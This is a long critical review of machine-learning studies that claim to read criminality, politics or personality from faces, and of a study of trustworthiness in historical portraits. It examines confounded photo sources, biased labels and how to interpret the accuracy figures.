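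The paper's most surprising claim is a "law of normality", which holds that non-criminals' faces resemble one another more than criminals' faces do. The sources of the photos could explain this more simply too. Companies may well want everyone to look pleasant and relaxed in the staff portraits on their websites, which would make the pictures more alike. Wu and Zhang could not rule this out because they had no second set of non-criminals' photos, taken for government documents.

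### What Wu and Zhang answered

In their reply, Wu and Zhang say they did control for obvious expressions such as smiles, though not for faint ones. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the composite non-criminals, even when prompted, and found only that those faces looked "somewhat more relaxed". Wu and Zhang suggest the disagreement may be cultural. Even if it is, that doesn't answer the criticism, because a relaxed face is still an expression, and a man may well look more relaxed in a portrait for his law firm than in one for a government office.

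The reply also confirms that the sources differed. The criminals' pictures were government-issued, like those on driving licences, while organisations such as estate agents and law firms had taken most of the non-criminals' pictures for their websites. Wu and Zhang apologise for not controlling for social and economic status, which they could not do because they had no access to the men's records. They expect that doing so would lower accuracy. This concession is considerable because half of the non-criminals had degrees and the paper gives no comparable figure for the criminals.

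They also concede that treating court convictions as true labels of who is a criminal was "a serious oversight on our part". A network trained on court decisions can learn whatever biases went into them, although the original paper had praised the software for having no biases from race, religion or past experience. Privacy International's *Chinese researchers claim AI can spot criminal faces* relays the same warning from criminologists, who noted that the labels contain judgements by police, prosecutors and courts.

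Wu and Zhang's study doesn't fit their defence that they only wanted to know whether machines could acquire "humanlike social perceptions of faces". To teach a network how people perceive faces, researchers need labels that record those perceptions. Wu and Zhang instead took their labels from convictions and police notices, and asked which features of a face "betray its owner's propensity for crimes". They did ask 50 students to judge seven composite faces, and found that the students' intuitions broadly matched the labels. That small experiment is relevant to social perception, but the network's 89.51% accuracy is not. The students may have shared a stereotype, and Datta and colleagues found that current image generators also reproduce stereotypes of criminality.

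Their last argument concerns precision. They put the share of criminals whom the network detects at 89%, the share of non-criminals whom it wrongly flags at 7%, and the base rate at 0.36%, which they call China's crime rate. The chance that a flagged man is a criminal is then

0.89 × 0.0036 / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) = 4.39%

The arithmetic is correct, and it rebuts the journalists' belief that nine in ten flagged men would be criminals. However, a crime rate measures crimes over a period, not the share of men who have ever committed one. If, hypothetically, 5% of men had convictions, 40% of flagged men would have one. The calculation also assumes that the network would work as well on men in the street as on the original photographs, which the critics deny. Wu and Zhang say they strongly oppose any practical use of their method.

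### Mugshots against other people's portraits

Hashemi and Hall's 2020 study reported higher accuracy but had a worse design. They trained a neural network on 5,000 mugshots and 5,000 pictures from five ordinary face datasets, all in greyscale, cropped to the face and resized to 128 by 128 pixels. In tenfold cross-validation, it classified 97% of the images correctly. Women appeared in 25% of the ordinary pictures but 4% of the mugshots, so Hashemi and Hall repeated the test with men alone and got much the same result.

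The mugshots came from Special Database 18, a collection that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distributes for research. Bowyer and colleagues compared the descriptions of the datasets and found several differences that matched the labels perfectly:

| | "Criminal" pictures | "Non-criminal" pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Source | NIST mugshot collection | Five other datasets |
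| Subject in front of the camera | A printed photograph | A living person |
| Camera | One model, the Kodak MegaPixel1 | Various |
| File format | PNG, which preserves every pixel | JPEG, which discards some detail |
| Greyscale | From the start | Converted from colour by the researchers |

A network could have reached 97% by learning any one of these. Digital cameras leave faint patterns of noise in their pictures. Forensic examiners use these patterns to identify cameras, and networks can learn to recognise them too. Cropping to the face doesn't remove the patterns, and neither does converting every picture to the same size and colour scheme, because the pixels still carry traces of how the original was made and stored. Resizing may even have added a clue. The mugshots were all at least 238 pixels wide and had to be shrunk, but some of the other pictures were only 87 pixels wide and had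 to be enlarged, which tends to blur them.

The faces also differed in ways that do not reveal character. The journalist Jon Keegan examined the NIST collection for Beautiful Public Data's *Special Database 18* (2023) and saw bandages, black eyes and fresh wounds. The pictures looked decades old. The collection also included 175 people under 18, two of them aged 12, while Hashemi and Hall had removed children from the non-criminal pictures to keep the ages similar.

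Hashemi and Hall also describe more mugshots than the collection seems to contain. They report 5,000 front views of 4,796 men and 204 women. The guide to the collection, Watson and Flanagan's *NIST Special Database 18 Mugshot Identification Database* (2016), lists 3,248 images of only 1,573 people. By the guide's counts, at least 1,446 of those images must be side views, which leaves at most 1,802 front views. Bowyer and colleagues noticed that the totals disagree and don't know why. Hashemi and Hall may have used other pictures that they didn't mention. If they counted copies of the same pictures, leakage would also have inflated the accuracy.

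Hashemi and Hall acknowledged that disparities between the image sources "might have slightly contributed" to the result, and wrote that it would be too ambitious to expect the same accuracy elsewhere. They had no evidence that the contribution was slight, because they ran no test that could separate the effect of the faces from that of the sources. They state in their retraction notice that they withdrew the paper because they had not sought ethics approval, so the retraction doesn't settle the scientific question.

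### Bowyer and colleagues' experiment

Bowyer and colleagues built their own classifier to show how easily such a result can arise. They took 1,721 front-facing mugshots from the NIST collection and the same number of pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of photographs of people in everyday settings. They labelled the mugshots "criminal" and the others "non-criminal".

They deliberately used an old and simple method. It divides a picture into small patches and counts how many edges in each patch run in each direction, which turns the picture into about 9,000 numbers. A support vector machine, a basic type of classifier, then finds the boundary that best separates the two groups. After training on 60% of the pictures, it labelled 95.86% of the rest correctly, nearly matching the accuracy of Hashemi and Hall's neural network.

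By itself, this result shows only that the task is easy. It doesn't rule out that the simple classifier recognised criminals by their faces. So Bowyer and colleagues tested it on 689 pictures from a third collection, FERET, which other researchers had assembled to test face recognition. They expected few or none of these people to have criminal convictions, but the classifier classified 63% of them as criminals.

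A classifier that had learned to detect criminality should have flagged almost nobody in FERET. If it had instead learned to tell its two training collections apart, it would sort pictures from a third by which of the two they resembled. FERET consists largely of posed portraits, so many of its pictures may have looked more like mugshots than like everyday snapshots, though Bowyer and colleagues did not test this.

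They also did not test Hashemi and Hall's own network, which might have done better on FERET. But Hashemi and Hall could have run this check themselves with any extra dataset, and neither they nor Wu and Zhang did. Their high accuracy has no value as evidence, because the experiment shows that two collections can produce a similar figure for reasons unrelated to crime. Pasquale (2018) similarly argues that a classifier may successfully sort the faces in its dataset, but that nobody should present it as a classifier of people in general without knowing how the dataset relates to them.

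The same mistake has misled researchers studying other subjects. Bowyer and colleagues describe a dataset for software that judges whether two people are related. The dataset's makers had cropped each pair of relatives from a single photograph. Other researchers then showed that comparing the colours of the two pictures, without analysing the faces, beat several published algorithms. Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any study of this kind in which the images for each label come from a different source, a rule that would have excluded both criminality papers.

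### Five photographs from one life

Bowyer and colleagues go further and argue that the idea of recognising criminals from photographs makes no sense. They imagine five photographs of one person, taken before the person has ever thought of committing a crime, after they have decided to commit one, between the crime and the arrest, in prison, and after release. They ask which of these a developer should label "criminal".

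Bowyer and colleagues argue that labelling all five photographs as criminal requires a belief in born criminals whose faces reveal their destiny. Starting the label at the second photograph implies that intending to commit a crime changes the face, and starting it at the third implies that committing the crime does. If the label starts at the fourth, a conviction must change the face, and the developer has to decide whether release changes it back. They find none of these beliefs tenable and conclude that the project is doomed.

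The argument is good, but it doesn't rule out a statistical correlation. A label can describe a person's whole life, such as whether they are ever convicted, and that can correlate with appearance even if nobody is born a criminal and committing a crime doesn't change anyone's face. Suppose that 80% of people with convictions are men, compared with 50% of everyone else. Software that did nothing except recognise men would then have an AUC of .65 for predicting convictions, by the same formula as for the eyeshadow rule.

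Wu and Zhang studied only men, which rules out that link, but poverty, illness or injury might leave visible traces among men too. Bowyer and colleagues mention fetal alcohol spectrum disorders, which can affect both the face and behaviour, though they say the vast majority of criminals have no such condition. This is a good reason to expect any link to be weak, but it still allows for one.

The argument does rule out software that works the way age estimation does. A person's age at any given time is the same in every country, but what counts as criminal varies with place and time. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of marijuana, which is illegal under US federal law but legal in some states. When a state changes its law, the correct label for a marijuana user may change overnight while the face stays the same, so a program that receives only the face cannot detect the change.

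The critics' argument rules out a general and accurate detector of criminals. It leaves open whether convicted people's faces differ slightly, on average, from other people's, and these two studies provide almost no evidence either way.

### What arrests and convictions record

Even if the photographs were perfectly matched, the labels would still be a problem. When Keegan asked NIST what it knew about the people in its mugshots, a spokesperson said the FBI had confirmed that they all had "criminal records", but referred him to the FBI for what that meant. The criminologist Sarah Lageson told Beautiful Public Data that mugshots basically reflect "who a police officer has decided to arrest". Bowyer and colleagues point out that American police arrested Rosa Parks and Martin Luther King Jr. for peaceful protest, so their mugshots would count as criminal faces too.

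Convictions are better evidence of guilt than arrests, but some are wrong. About 95% of American convictions follow a plea deal, and a guilty plea isn't proof of guilt. Among people who were convicted and later cleared, 15% had pleaded guilty (66% in drug cases). These figures can't be used to estimate how many convictions are wrong, because they cover only people who cleared their names. The "non-criminal" label is no more reliable, because nobody checked whether the people in the ordinary datasets had ever broken the law.

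Mistakes in the labels also make the 97% accuracy harder to believe. Suppose that 5% of the people in the mugshots had committed no crime, and that 5% of the people in the other pictures had. A network that identified offenders perfectly would agree with the labels only 95% of the time. It could score higher only by using something else that matched the labels, such as the source of the picture.

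If the mistakes are systematic, a classifier can also learn them. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents that police recorded in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016. Arrest rates varied greatly by place and type of offence. For robbery and assault, police were more likely to arrest white offenders than Black offenders, largely because they made fewer arrests in areas where more of the offenders were Black. For murder and rape, the rates were similar after the researchers accounted for differences between states.

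This complicates the common criticism that arrest data always exaggerate offending by minorities. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence of such exaggeration for drug and traffic offences, but the bias in their own data was often in the opposite direction. They also looked only at crimes known to the police. For face studies, the existence of bias matters more than its direction. A network trained on arrests can learn to recognise the kinds of people police arrest in a given place, who may differ from those who commit crimes there.

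Faces can also influence legal decisions directly. Bergstrom and West suggest that Wu and Zhang's network may have learned what makes a man "convictable, rather than criminal", and cite research in which juries more often convicted unattractive defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) later provided much stronger evidence of this effect in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*. They trained a network on mugshots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to predict which defendants a judge would jail before trial. All the pictures came from one county's records, so the network couldn't succeed by distinguishing police photographs from website portraits.

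The network's AUC was .625, far below Wu and Zhang's .95. The two studies predict different outcomes, so the gap doesn't measure how much the mixed sources added to Wu and Zhang's result, but it gives some idea of how large a real effect in this area may be. The effect was still large in practice. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants whose faces the network rated riskiest 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter it rated safest. The jailing rates for people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes differed by only 4.8 points.

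Race, age, gender and skin colour did not fully account for the network's predictions. To find out what else it was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan altered faces to raise or lower its score and asked people to describe what had changed. People repeatedly mentioned grooming and the fullness of the face, and judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well-groomed or had fuller, rounder faces. In a separate experiment, the researchers randomly assigned versions of the faces to people playing the role of judge, who jailed the less groomed and thinner-faced versions more often. This is good evidence that appearance affects such decisions, at least in the laboratory.

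Ludwig and Mullainathan stress that their network predicts judges' decisions, not defendants' behaviour. They tentatively conclude that defendants' faces mislead the judges. Being in jail before trial changes a defendant's chances of pleading guilty, so decisions about jail can affect the labels that later studies use. A man who looks unkempt may therefore be more likely to be convicted than an equally guilty man who looks tidy. A network trained on convictions could then learn to associate an unkempt look with crime even if the two were unrelated.

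Researchers who still want to test whether faces reveal criminality would need a much better comparison. An earlier study of human judges repeated the error of taking the two groups' pictures from different sources, using mugshots for criminals and campus photographs of students for the rest. Bowyer and colleagues report that a later study used photographs from a single source and found accuracy that was low, though above chance. They suggest testing software on pairs of identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or on two similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph, which would rule out differences in camera, lighting and file format. They would also keep the test pictures from the researchers, to stop them adjusting the method until it scored well. Even with twins, the one without a record may also have committed crimes and not been caught.

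## Does any signal remain when photographs are standardised?

Researchers can separate faces from photographic habits most directly by taking the photographs themselves. If everyone wears the same shirt and sits at the same distance from the same camera, with clean skin and a blank expression, the trait can't be revealed by a baseball cap, a filter or a low camera angle. A classifier that still predicts the trait must be using something about the people themselves. Wang called for tests of this kind in 2022. The 2017 study of sexual orientation and both of its replications used dating-site pictures, so the evidence below comes from research on politics and personality.

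Standardised photographs still show the effects of habits and grooming. Sun, smoking and skin care affect the skin, and weight changes the outline of the face. Plucked eyebrows are still visible without make-up, and years of smiling or frowning may show in a face at rest. Age, sex and ethnicity are visible too, so researchers have to match people on them or adjust for them. A classifier that relied on skin or weight would still be using information from the face, but its success would provide very little evidence about genes or hormones.

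Standardising photographs also limits what a study can show. *Personality judgments from everyday images of faces* points out that laboratory pictures isolate subtle differences between faces but leave open how people judge the varied pictures they see online. The same limit applies to software, so a program's results on laboratory pictures can't show how well it would do on Facebook.

### Political orientation from profile pictures

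*Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used one profile picture from each of 1,085,795 people. Most were American, British or Canadian users of a dating site, and 108,018 were American Facebook users. A newer face-recognition network, VGGFace2, turned each picture into a face vector of 2,048 numbers, and a logistic regression was trained to distinguish self-described liberals from conservatives using these vectors.

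The AUC for predicting political orientation was .72 for American dating-site users and between .70 and .73 for the other groups. When trained on American dating-site users, the model scored .71 on Facebook users and .67 on British dating-site users, so it had not merely learned the quirks of one website. Rule and Ambady had already reported in *Democrats and Republicans Can Be Differentiated from Their Faces* (2010) that people can judge political affiliation from faces, but Kosinski puts human accuracy at only about 55%.

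These figures cover only people at the two ends of the scale. About half of the dating site's users called themselves centrists, chose another label or said they didn't know, and Kosinski left them out. Including them would have made the task harder.

In the United States, white people, men and older people are more likely to be conservative, and faces show ethnicity, sex and age. Kosinski therefore recalculated the AUC using only pairs of the same sex and ethnicity who were no more than a year apart in age. It fell to .68 for American and Canadian dating-site users, .65 for British ones and .71 for Facebook users. The matching relied on software estimates of age, sex and ethnicity, with only four ethnic categories. For part of the Facebook sample, Kosinski instead used self-reported age and sex and a research assistant's ethnic labels. The AUC was again .71, so errors in the software don't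 explain much of the remaining accuracy. But broad categories such as "white" still contain people of very different ancestry, who may also differ in their politics.

Kosinski then tested some elements of self-presentation in the Facebook pictures. Head angle alone gave an AUC of .58 and emotional expression .57, while glasses and facial hair were barely better than chance. Together they reached .59, far below the full model's .73. This gap is weak evidence that the model relied on face shape, because the test left out make-up, lighting and picture quality, and the emotions it covered did not include happiness. Kosinski accepts that better measurements of such features might "fully account for the predictability", and suggests standardised photographs as the next step.

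### Smiles and collars in Denmark

Two years later, Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, looked more closely at what information such a model uses. They used campaign photographs of candidates in Denmark's 2017 local elections and labelled each candidate left-wing or right-wing by party. They kept 3,288 pictures by their main count, though the paper also gives totals of 3,323 and 3,233. They converted the pictures to greyscale because red and blue stand for left and right in Danish politics.

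Their network labelled 61% of the men and 61% of the women correctly, where guessing would get 50%. It had originally labelled 65% of the men correctly, but a heat map showed that it was using shirt collars, which the usual crop around the face had left in, and accuracy fell when the researchers cropped the men's pictures more tightly. If women made up the same share of the final sample as of the original candidates, the test set had about 340 men, and the difference amounts to only about 14 of them. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but the collars are a good reason to distrust any study that assumes a cropped picture shows only the face.

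The network tended to rate smiling candidates as right-wing. Its scores correlated with happy expressions at .17 for men and .15 for women. Attractive women also tended to get more right-wing scores (a correlation of .11), but attractiveness made no clear difference for men. Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the network's scores, so most of what it used remains unexplained.

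Rasmussen and colleagues also tested the network on members of the Danish parliament, where it correctly classified 61% of the women and 57% of the men. Politicians had supplied every picture in the study for public use, and parties of the left and right may want their candidates to look different.

### The laboratory study

In *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) ran their test on standardised photographs of 591 people, recruited at a private American university in 2018 and 2019. The participants' average age was 22, and 57% were women.

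Under the study's protocol, every participant wore a black T-shirt, which staff adjusted with binder clips to hide other clothes. Participants took off their jewellery, shaved any facial hair, and cleaned their faces until a fresh wipe came away without make-up on it. Ties, pins and a headband held their hair back. They sat upright against a neutral background, four and a half feet from a camera at eye level. Staff made sure the head wasn't turned by checking that both ears looked the same size, and told participants to breathe out slowly and relax every muscle in the face. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis picked the best shot of each person and cropped it from the hairline to the chin.

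Participants had also answered five questions about their voting and their general, social and economic views, and the researchers averaged the answers into one score. The sample leaned heavily left. Of the 589 people who stated a party affiliation, 341 were Democrats and 49 were Republicans, so the model was mostly distinguishing very liberal students from less liberal ones.

VGGFace2 turned each photograph into 256 numbers, and a penalised linear regression used them to predict each person's political score after training on everyone else. To remove the effects of age, sex and ethnicity, Kosinski and colleagues first predicted political scores from those three traits, then used the 256 numbers to predict what was left over. These predictions correlated with the leftover scores at .22 (95% confidence interval .15 to .30), and the correlation was also .22 among the 436 white participants.

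Something in the photographs was related to politics. The participants had filled in many questionnaires for another study, so the researchers could have tested many traits and found a correlation with politics by luck. But even if they had tried dozens, a correlation of .22 among 591 people would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

### How large is a correlation of .22?

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one variable that the other accounts for. Here that share is 0.22², or about 5%, which leaves about 95% of the variation in political scores unexplained.

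By the formulas used earlier for head angles, a correlation of .22 corresponds to an AUC of about .63, with a confidence interval from .58 to .67. Kosinski and colleagues use an equivalent conversion when they turn the 2021 study's AUC of .72 into a correlation of .38, so the results can go side by side:

| What the model judged | Correlation | Variation explained | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile pictures, American dating site | .38 | 14% | .72 |
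| The same, matched on age, sex and ethnicity | .31 | 10% | .68 |
| Laboratory photographs, adjusted for age, sex and ethnicity | .22 | 5% | .63 |
| Politicians' portraits, using the laboratory model | .13 | 2% | .57 |

The conversion treats people as two equal groups, liberals and conservatives. The students in the laboratory were spread along a scale, and many pairs hardly differed. The model would correctly identify the more liberal of two randomly chosen students about 57% of the time, if both sets of scores follow bell curves.

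The studies differ in too many other ways for the drop from .31 to .22 to measure how much of the signal came from self-presentation. The laboratory model was trained on fewer than 600 people instead of hundreds of thousands, which would lower its accuracy, and its sample included moderates, whom the 2021 study excluded.

Kosinski and colleagues compare their correlation of .22 with the correlation between job interviews and later job performance, which they put at .20. A more modest comparison comes from their own sample, where age, sex and ethnicity together predicted politics with a correlation of .23, almost entirely because the women were more liberal. With age, sex and ethnicity accounted for, a standardised photograph of a student's face predicted their politics about as well as the student's sex did.

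### Could people see it too?

The abstract misleadingly gives human raters a correlation of .21, nearly the same as the algorithm's. The raters were 1,026 Mechanical Turk workers who each judged up to five faces. A single worker's rating had a correlation of .02 with the photographed person's real politics, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The researchers then averaged the ratings of several workers, which cancels some of their individual errors. The correlation rose to .05 with five raters per face and .14 with nine, and peaked at .21 with eleven. But only 145 of the 591 faces had that many ratings. With twelve raters it was .16, on 94 faces, and with thirteen it was back to .02, on 59 faces. Kosinski and colleagues attributed this decline to the shrinking number of faces. The small sample also makes the peak uncertain, with a confidence interval from .05 to .36.

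Averaging can't explain the peak of .21 either. Even if raters' errors are independent, averaging k raters multiplies the correlation by no more than √k, so eleven raters could raise .02 to only about .07. The faces with eleven ratings were probably easier to judge, or produced a high correlation by chance. People may have a slight ability to see political leanings in these photographs, but .21 is a poor estimate of it.

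### The test on politicians

In the third part of the study, Kosinski and colleagues applied the model trained on the white students to official portraits of 3,401 American, British and Canadian politicians. (The party counts in the paper add up to 3,332.) Its scores correlated with party at .13 overall, .15 in the United States and Canada, and .08 in Britain. The correlation was similar for men and women and for smiling and unsmiling faces.

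The test on politicians is better evidence than another test on students would have been. The model was trained on people without make-up, beards or smiles, so it could not have learned how conservatives groom themselves for the camera. If the laboratory result were a fluke or due to something peculiar to the sessions, the model would probably not work on politicians.

The reported significance test checks only whether the correlation differs from zero. But portraits of left-wing and right-wing politicians differ in many ways, so a model with almost arbitrary weights might make predictions that correlate slightly with party, in one direction or the other. A more demanding check would repeatedly shuffle the students' political scores, retrain the model, and count how often it did as well on the politicians. Voters and parties also selected the people in the portraits, and the researchers acknowledge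 that politicians' faces may differ because voters on the left and right prefer different faces.

### What might the laboratory model have used?

The researchers made a heat map much like the one in the 2017 study. The philtrum (the groove above the upper lip), the eyes and eyebrows, the bridge of the nose and the corners of the mouth mattered most. Hair and background had almost no influence, so the protocol had controlled for those. The eyebrows may still have reflected grooming, because face wipes remove eyebrow pencil but don't undo plucking, and the protocol describes nothing that would.

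Several other explanations had little support. Skin colour, eye colour and software ratings of emotional expression did not predict politics, although such software may miss traces of expression in a relaxed face. Body mass index did not predict politics significantly either, but only 274 of the white participants had reported their height and weight, so a weak effect could easily have been missed.

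The researchers also measured the faces, but the ratio of facial width to height, which earlier studies had linked to aggression, had no predictive value. That fits *Facial Width-to-Height Ratio Does Not Predict Self-Reported Behavioral Tendencies (2024)*, first published in 2017, in which Kosinski tested the ratio on 137,163 people. The paper also shows how unreliable measurements from ordinary pictures can be. Ratios from two pictures of the same person correlated at only .60, rising to .76 in the sharpest pictures.

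Only one measurement correlated with politics, the size of the lower face, which tended to be smaller in liberals (r = −.14). In average face outlines of the most liberal and most conservative quarters, the liberals' noses and lips also sat slightly lower.

Tipping the head forward produces this combination, just as raising the camera does. The nose moves down in the picture and the distance from nose to chin shrinks. The correlation of −.14 corresponds to a difference of about 2.5% in lower-face size between equal-sized groups of liberals and conservatives. In the simplified face used earlier to illustrate camera height, an average difference in tilt of 4 to 5 degrees would produce it.

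The researchers told people to keep the chin at a right angle to the body, so an average difference in head tilt that large between the groups would be surprising. A smaller difference could still account for part of the result. Kosinski and colleagues accept that head orientation might have played some role, and they tried to limit its effect by averaging the face vectors of each picture and its mirror image. Averaging evens out a head turned to the left or right, but it doesn't correct a forward tilt, which is the same in both images. Three-dimensional scans, which they recommend, would settle whether head tilt contributed to the result.

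Lower-face size can't fully explain the model's accuracy. By itself it predicted political orientation with a correlation of only .11, half that of the full model, and adding it to the full model didn't improve the predictions.

### "Inherent" features

Kosinski and colleagues argue that links between faces and politics should not be surprising, and they describe three ways these could arise. People may treat someone with a dominant-looking jaw as dominant until that person becomes so. Genes, hormones or poverty may affect both the face and political views. A person's character may also change the face over the years, through diet, drinking, sun exposure or habitual smiling.

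These suggestions are reasonable and make a correlation of zero unlikely, but they don't favour any one explanation of the .22. They also conflict with the paper's public significance statement, where Kosinski and colleagues say that the results point to "inherent facial characteristics, which are largely beyond an individual's control". Diet, drinking and sun exposure are at least partly within a person's control. The study photographed each person on one occasion, so it can't show that the features it used would still be there a year later. The result supports the narrower claim that some information about politics remains in a face after staff have removed the most obvious kinds of self-presentation.

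### Personality from self-chosen pictures

Psychologists commonly describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict people's own questionnaire scores on all five. The team included staff from the companies AIPictor and BestFitMe. Their 12,447 Russian-speaking volunteers uploaded 31,367 pictures, following instructions to face the camera with no make-up and a neutral expression.

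For 1,245 people who were not in the training data, the correlations between predicted and actual scores ranged from .14 for openness in women to .36 for conscientiousness in men, with an average of .243. The researchers equate this average with correctly guessing which of two people scores higher on a trait 58% of the time.

Instructions to volunteers at home standardise photographs much less than a laboratory protocol does. Kachur and colleagues concede that make-up, angle, slight expressions and other choices are "inseparable" from the face itself in their pictures. A conscientious person may well follow the instructions more carefully, which would help to explain why conscientiousness was the easiest trait to predict. Age may also have helped, because the volunteers were between 18 and 60, conscientiousness tends to rise with age, and the researchers describe no adjustment for age.

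Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, accept that studies like this find real patterns. They object that high accuracy doesn't show what produced the pattern, and that none of the studies they review established that its model measured the intended trait. They are right, and the objection matters more for personality than for politics, where a person's party is at least a plain fact. But they are unfair to Kachur's team when they quote the phrase "a potential biological basis" as if it described the link between faces and personality. Kachur's team used it to describe the way the predicted traits correlated with one another, and gave picture quality as another explanation in the next sentence.

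Kachur and colleagues' table of earlier results includes a 2017 study by Hu and others that used three-dimensional scans taken under controlled conditions. For 405 men, its correlations with the five traits ranged from .11 to .21. For 429 women, they ranged from −.06 to .11, averaging almost exactly zero, whereas Kachur's networks averaged .25 for women. The methods and samples differ, so self-presentation may not explain the whole gap, but personality seems to be much harder to detect from women's faces when the women don't take the pictures themselves.

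### Personality scores for business graduates

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) applied an updated version of Kachur's algorithm to the LinkedIn pictures of 96,909 graduates of American business schools. They called the resulting scores the "Photo Big 5" and tested whether these predicted careers.

*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* ranked graduates by the pay that their combined personality scores predicted. Men in the top fifth earned 8.4% more in their first job than men in the bottom fifth, and the difference for women was 11.8%. After adjusting for school, race, age, attractiveness and several features of the picture, including smiling, glasses and blur, the differences fell to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. For comparison, the adjusted pay gap between white and Black men in the sample was 3.5%. A 2026 version of the paper adds that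 graduates earned more when their predicted traits suited their occupation.

The pay figures are estimates that a data company, Revelio Labs, worked out from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The study therefore shows that the scores predict which kinds of job people hold, but it can't show that two people in the same post earn different amounts.

Many of the men also probably posted their picture after starting the job it was supposed to predict, since they were about 30 when they graduated but looked 34 on average in the pictures. A bank or consulting firm may pay for a good portrait, or expect its staff to look a certain way. The adjustments for blur and smiling would correct for only part of these effects.

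Guenzel and colleagues give two main reasons to trust the scores. First, for 273 people they had a second picture from a business-school directory, taken eight years earlier on average, and the two sets of scores agreed fairly well, with slopes between .57 and .69. This shows that the algorithm detects something lasting about a person, but not necessarily personality, since a face-recognition network is built to produce similar numbers for the same face. Second, people with high conscientiousness scores tended to have attended better schools, which fits questionnaire studies linking conscientiousness to academic success.

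Their summary statistics contain a warning, however. In Kachur's questionnaires, men who were more agreeable also tended to be more conscientious and more extraverted. Among the LinkedIn men, the algorithm's scores show the opposite:

| Pair of traits (men) | Questionnaires, Kachur and colleagues | Photo scores, Guenzel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | .41 | −.30 |
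| Agreeableness and extraversion | .32 | −.40 |
| Conscientiousness and openness | −.12 | .64 |

Business graduates are a selected group, and selection can weaken or even reverse a correlation, but it would be surprising if it reversed three this strongly. More likely, the scores for men measure something other than the traits they are named after, at least on LinkedIn pictures. The scores could still predict careers, just as the quality of someone's clothes might.

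The researchers describe the features behind the scores as immutable, or at least difficult to alter. *Knowledge at Wharton's Can Your Face Predict Your Salary*, an article from the business school of two of the researchers, says personality may also be linked to how people present themselves in photographs. Guenzel and colleagues say they don't advocate using the scores to screen job applicants, a practice they call statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form".

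## Do the same faults appear in studies of old portraits and of autism?

In a 2020 study in Nature Communications, Lou Safra and colleagues used faces in old portraits to investigate whether Europeans had come to trust one another more over five centuries. The papers on autism are more like the criminality studies, but they use children's faces and have a medical purpose.

### Scoring painted faces

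Safra's group trained their software on avatars, computer-generated faces built to look more or less trustworthy. OpenFace, a free program, estimated how strongly the muscles in each face were contracted, as in a smile. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then learned to predict from these contractions how trustworthy people would find the face. The score therefore estimates how trustworthy a person looks, not whether they could be trusted.

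The researchers applied the model to 1,962 portraits from the National Portrait Gallery in London, all painted during the sitter's lifetime, and as many as 3,927 from the Web Gallery of Art, an online collection. *When painting reveals increases in social trust*, an announcement by the French research organisation CNRS, gives two examples from the London collection. Thomas Cranmer's portrait, painted in 1545–46, got a low score, and Sir Matthew Wood's, painted in 1815–16, got a high one.

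Scores rose between 1500 and 2000 in both collections, after adjustment for the sitter's gender and perceived dominance. The rise was too consistent to be due to chance, but it was small, as the researchers later acknowledged. Scores also rose with GDP per capita, which the researchers took as a sign that people in richer societies trust one another more.

Any two things that rise over five centuries will be correlated, whether or not they are connected. One way to check is to add the year to the model and see whether wealth still predicts the scores. Safra, Chevallier and colleagues (2022), in *Author Correction*, did this with another indicator of wealth, the number of book titles per head of population. They also tested whether scores differed in times of armed conflict. The table gives the coefficients:

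| What might predict the score | National Portrait Gallery | Web Gallery of Art |
|---|---|---|
| Book titles per head | 0.35 (p < .001) | 0.29 (p = .006) |
| Book titles per head, adjusted for year | 0.21 (p = .001) | 0.14 (p = .208) |
| Armed conflict | 0.01 (p > .25) | 0.00 (p > .25) |

The link with book titles remained after the adjustment in the London collection but not in the larger one. Armed conflict made no detectable difference in either. This counts slightly against the idea that portraits reflect the social climate, although war can also bring people together.

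### From a painted smile to a trusting society

The scores are a poor guide even to perceived trustworthiness. Spanton and Guest point out that the scores correlated at only .22 with people's ratings of real faces, so the ratings account for about 5% of the variation in the scores. Safra and colleagues explain the low correlation, but their explanation doesn't make the scores a better guide. They reply that a low figure is to be expected because the avatars had no hair or skin texture and the model learned only the part of first impressions that people share.

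A weak measure can still reveal a real trend, because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of portraits, but the effects of changes in painting don't. If it became fashionable to be painted with a slight smile, the scores would rise even if people trusted their neighbours no more than before. Safra and colleagues cite historical work on a "Smile Revolution" as support for their result, but such a change is also a rival explanation for it. Dating-site photographs have the same problem of self-presentation, though in a portrait the painter is involved as well as the sitter.

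Spanton and Guest mainly object that the original article conflated perceived trustworthiness with trusting behaviour. Its authors called their results "suggestive of an actual shift in social trust" and wrote in the abstract that the rise paralleled a decline in violence and the growth of democratic values. Spanton and Guest found no primary analysis of violence in the article. The link with democracy was not significant in one collection and disappeared in the other once the model included the year.

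They also point out that most of the raters whose judgments the model imitates were modern Westerners, who may not see a Tudor face as the Tudors did. The sitters were mostly rich white men, so even a real change among them might not extend to anyone else.

According to RealKM (2021), the journal added a note about the criticisms eight days after publication. In the correction, published in September 2022, Safra and colleagues changed "trustworthiness" to "perceived trustworthiness" throughout, including in the title, and removed violence and democracy from the results stated in the abstract. They also accepted that the trend might be limited to the elite, and that they had assumed people in different centuries read faces in the same way.

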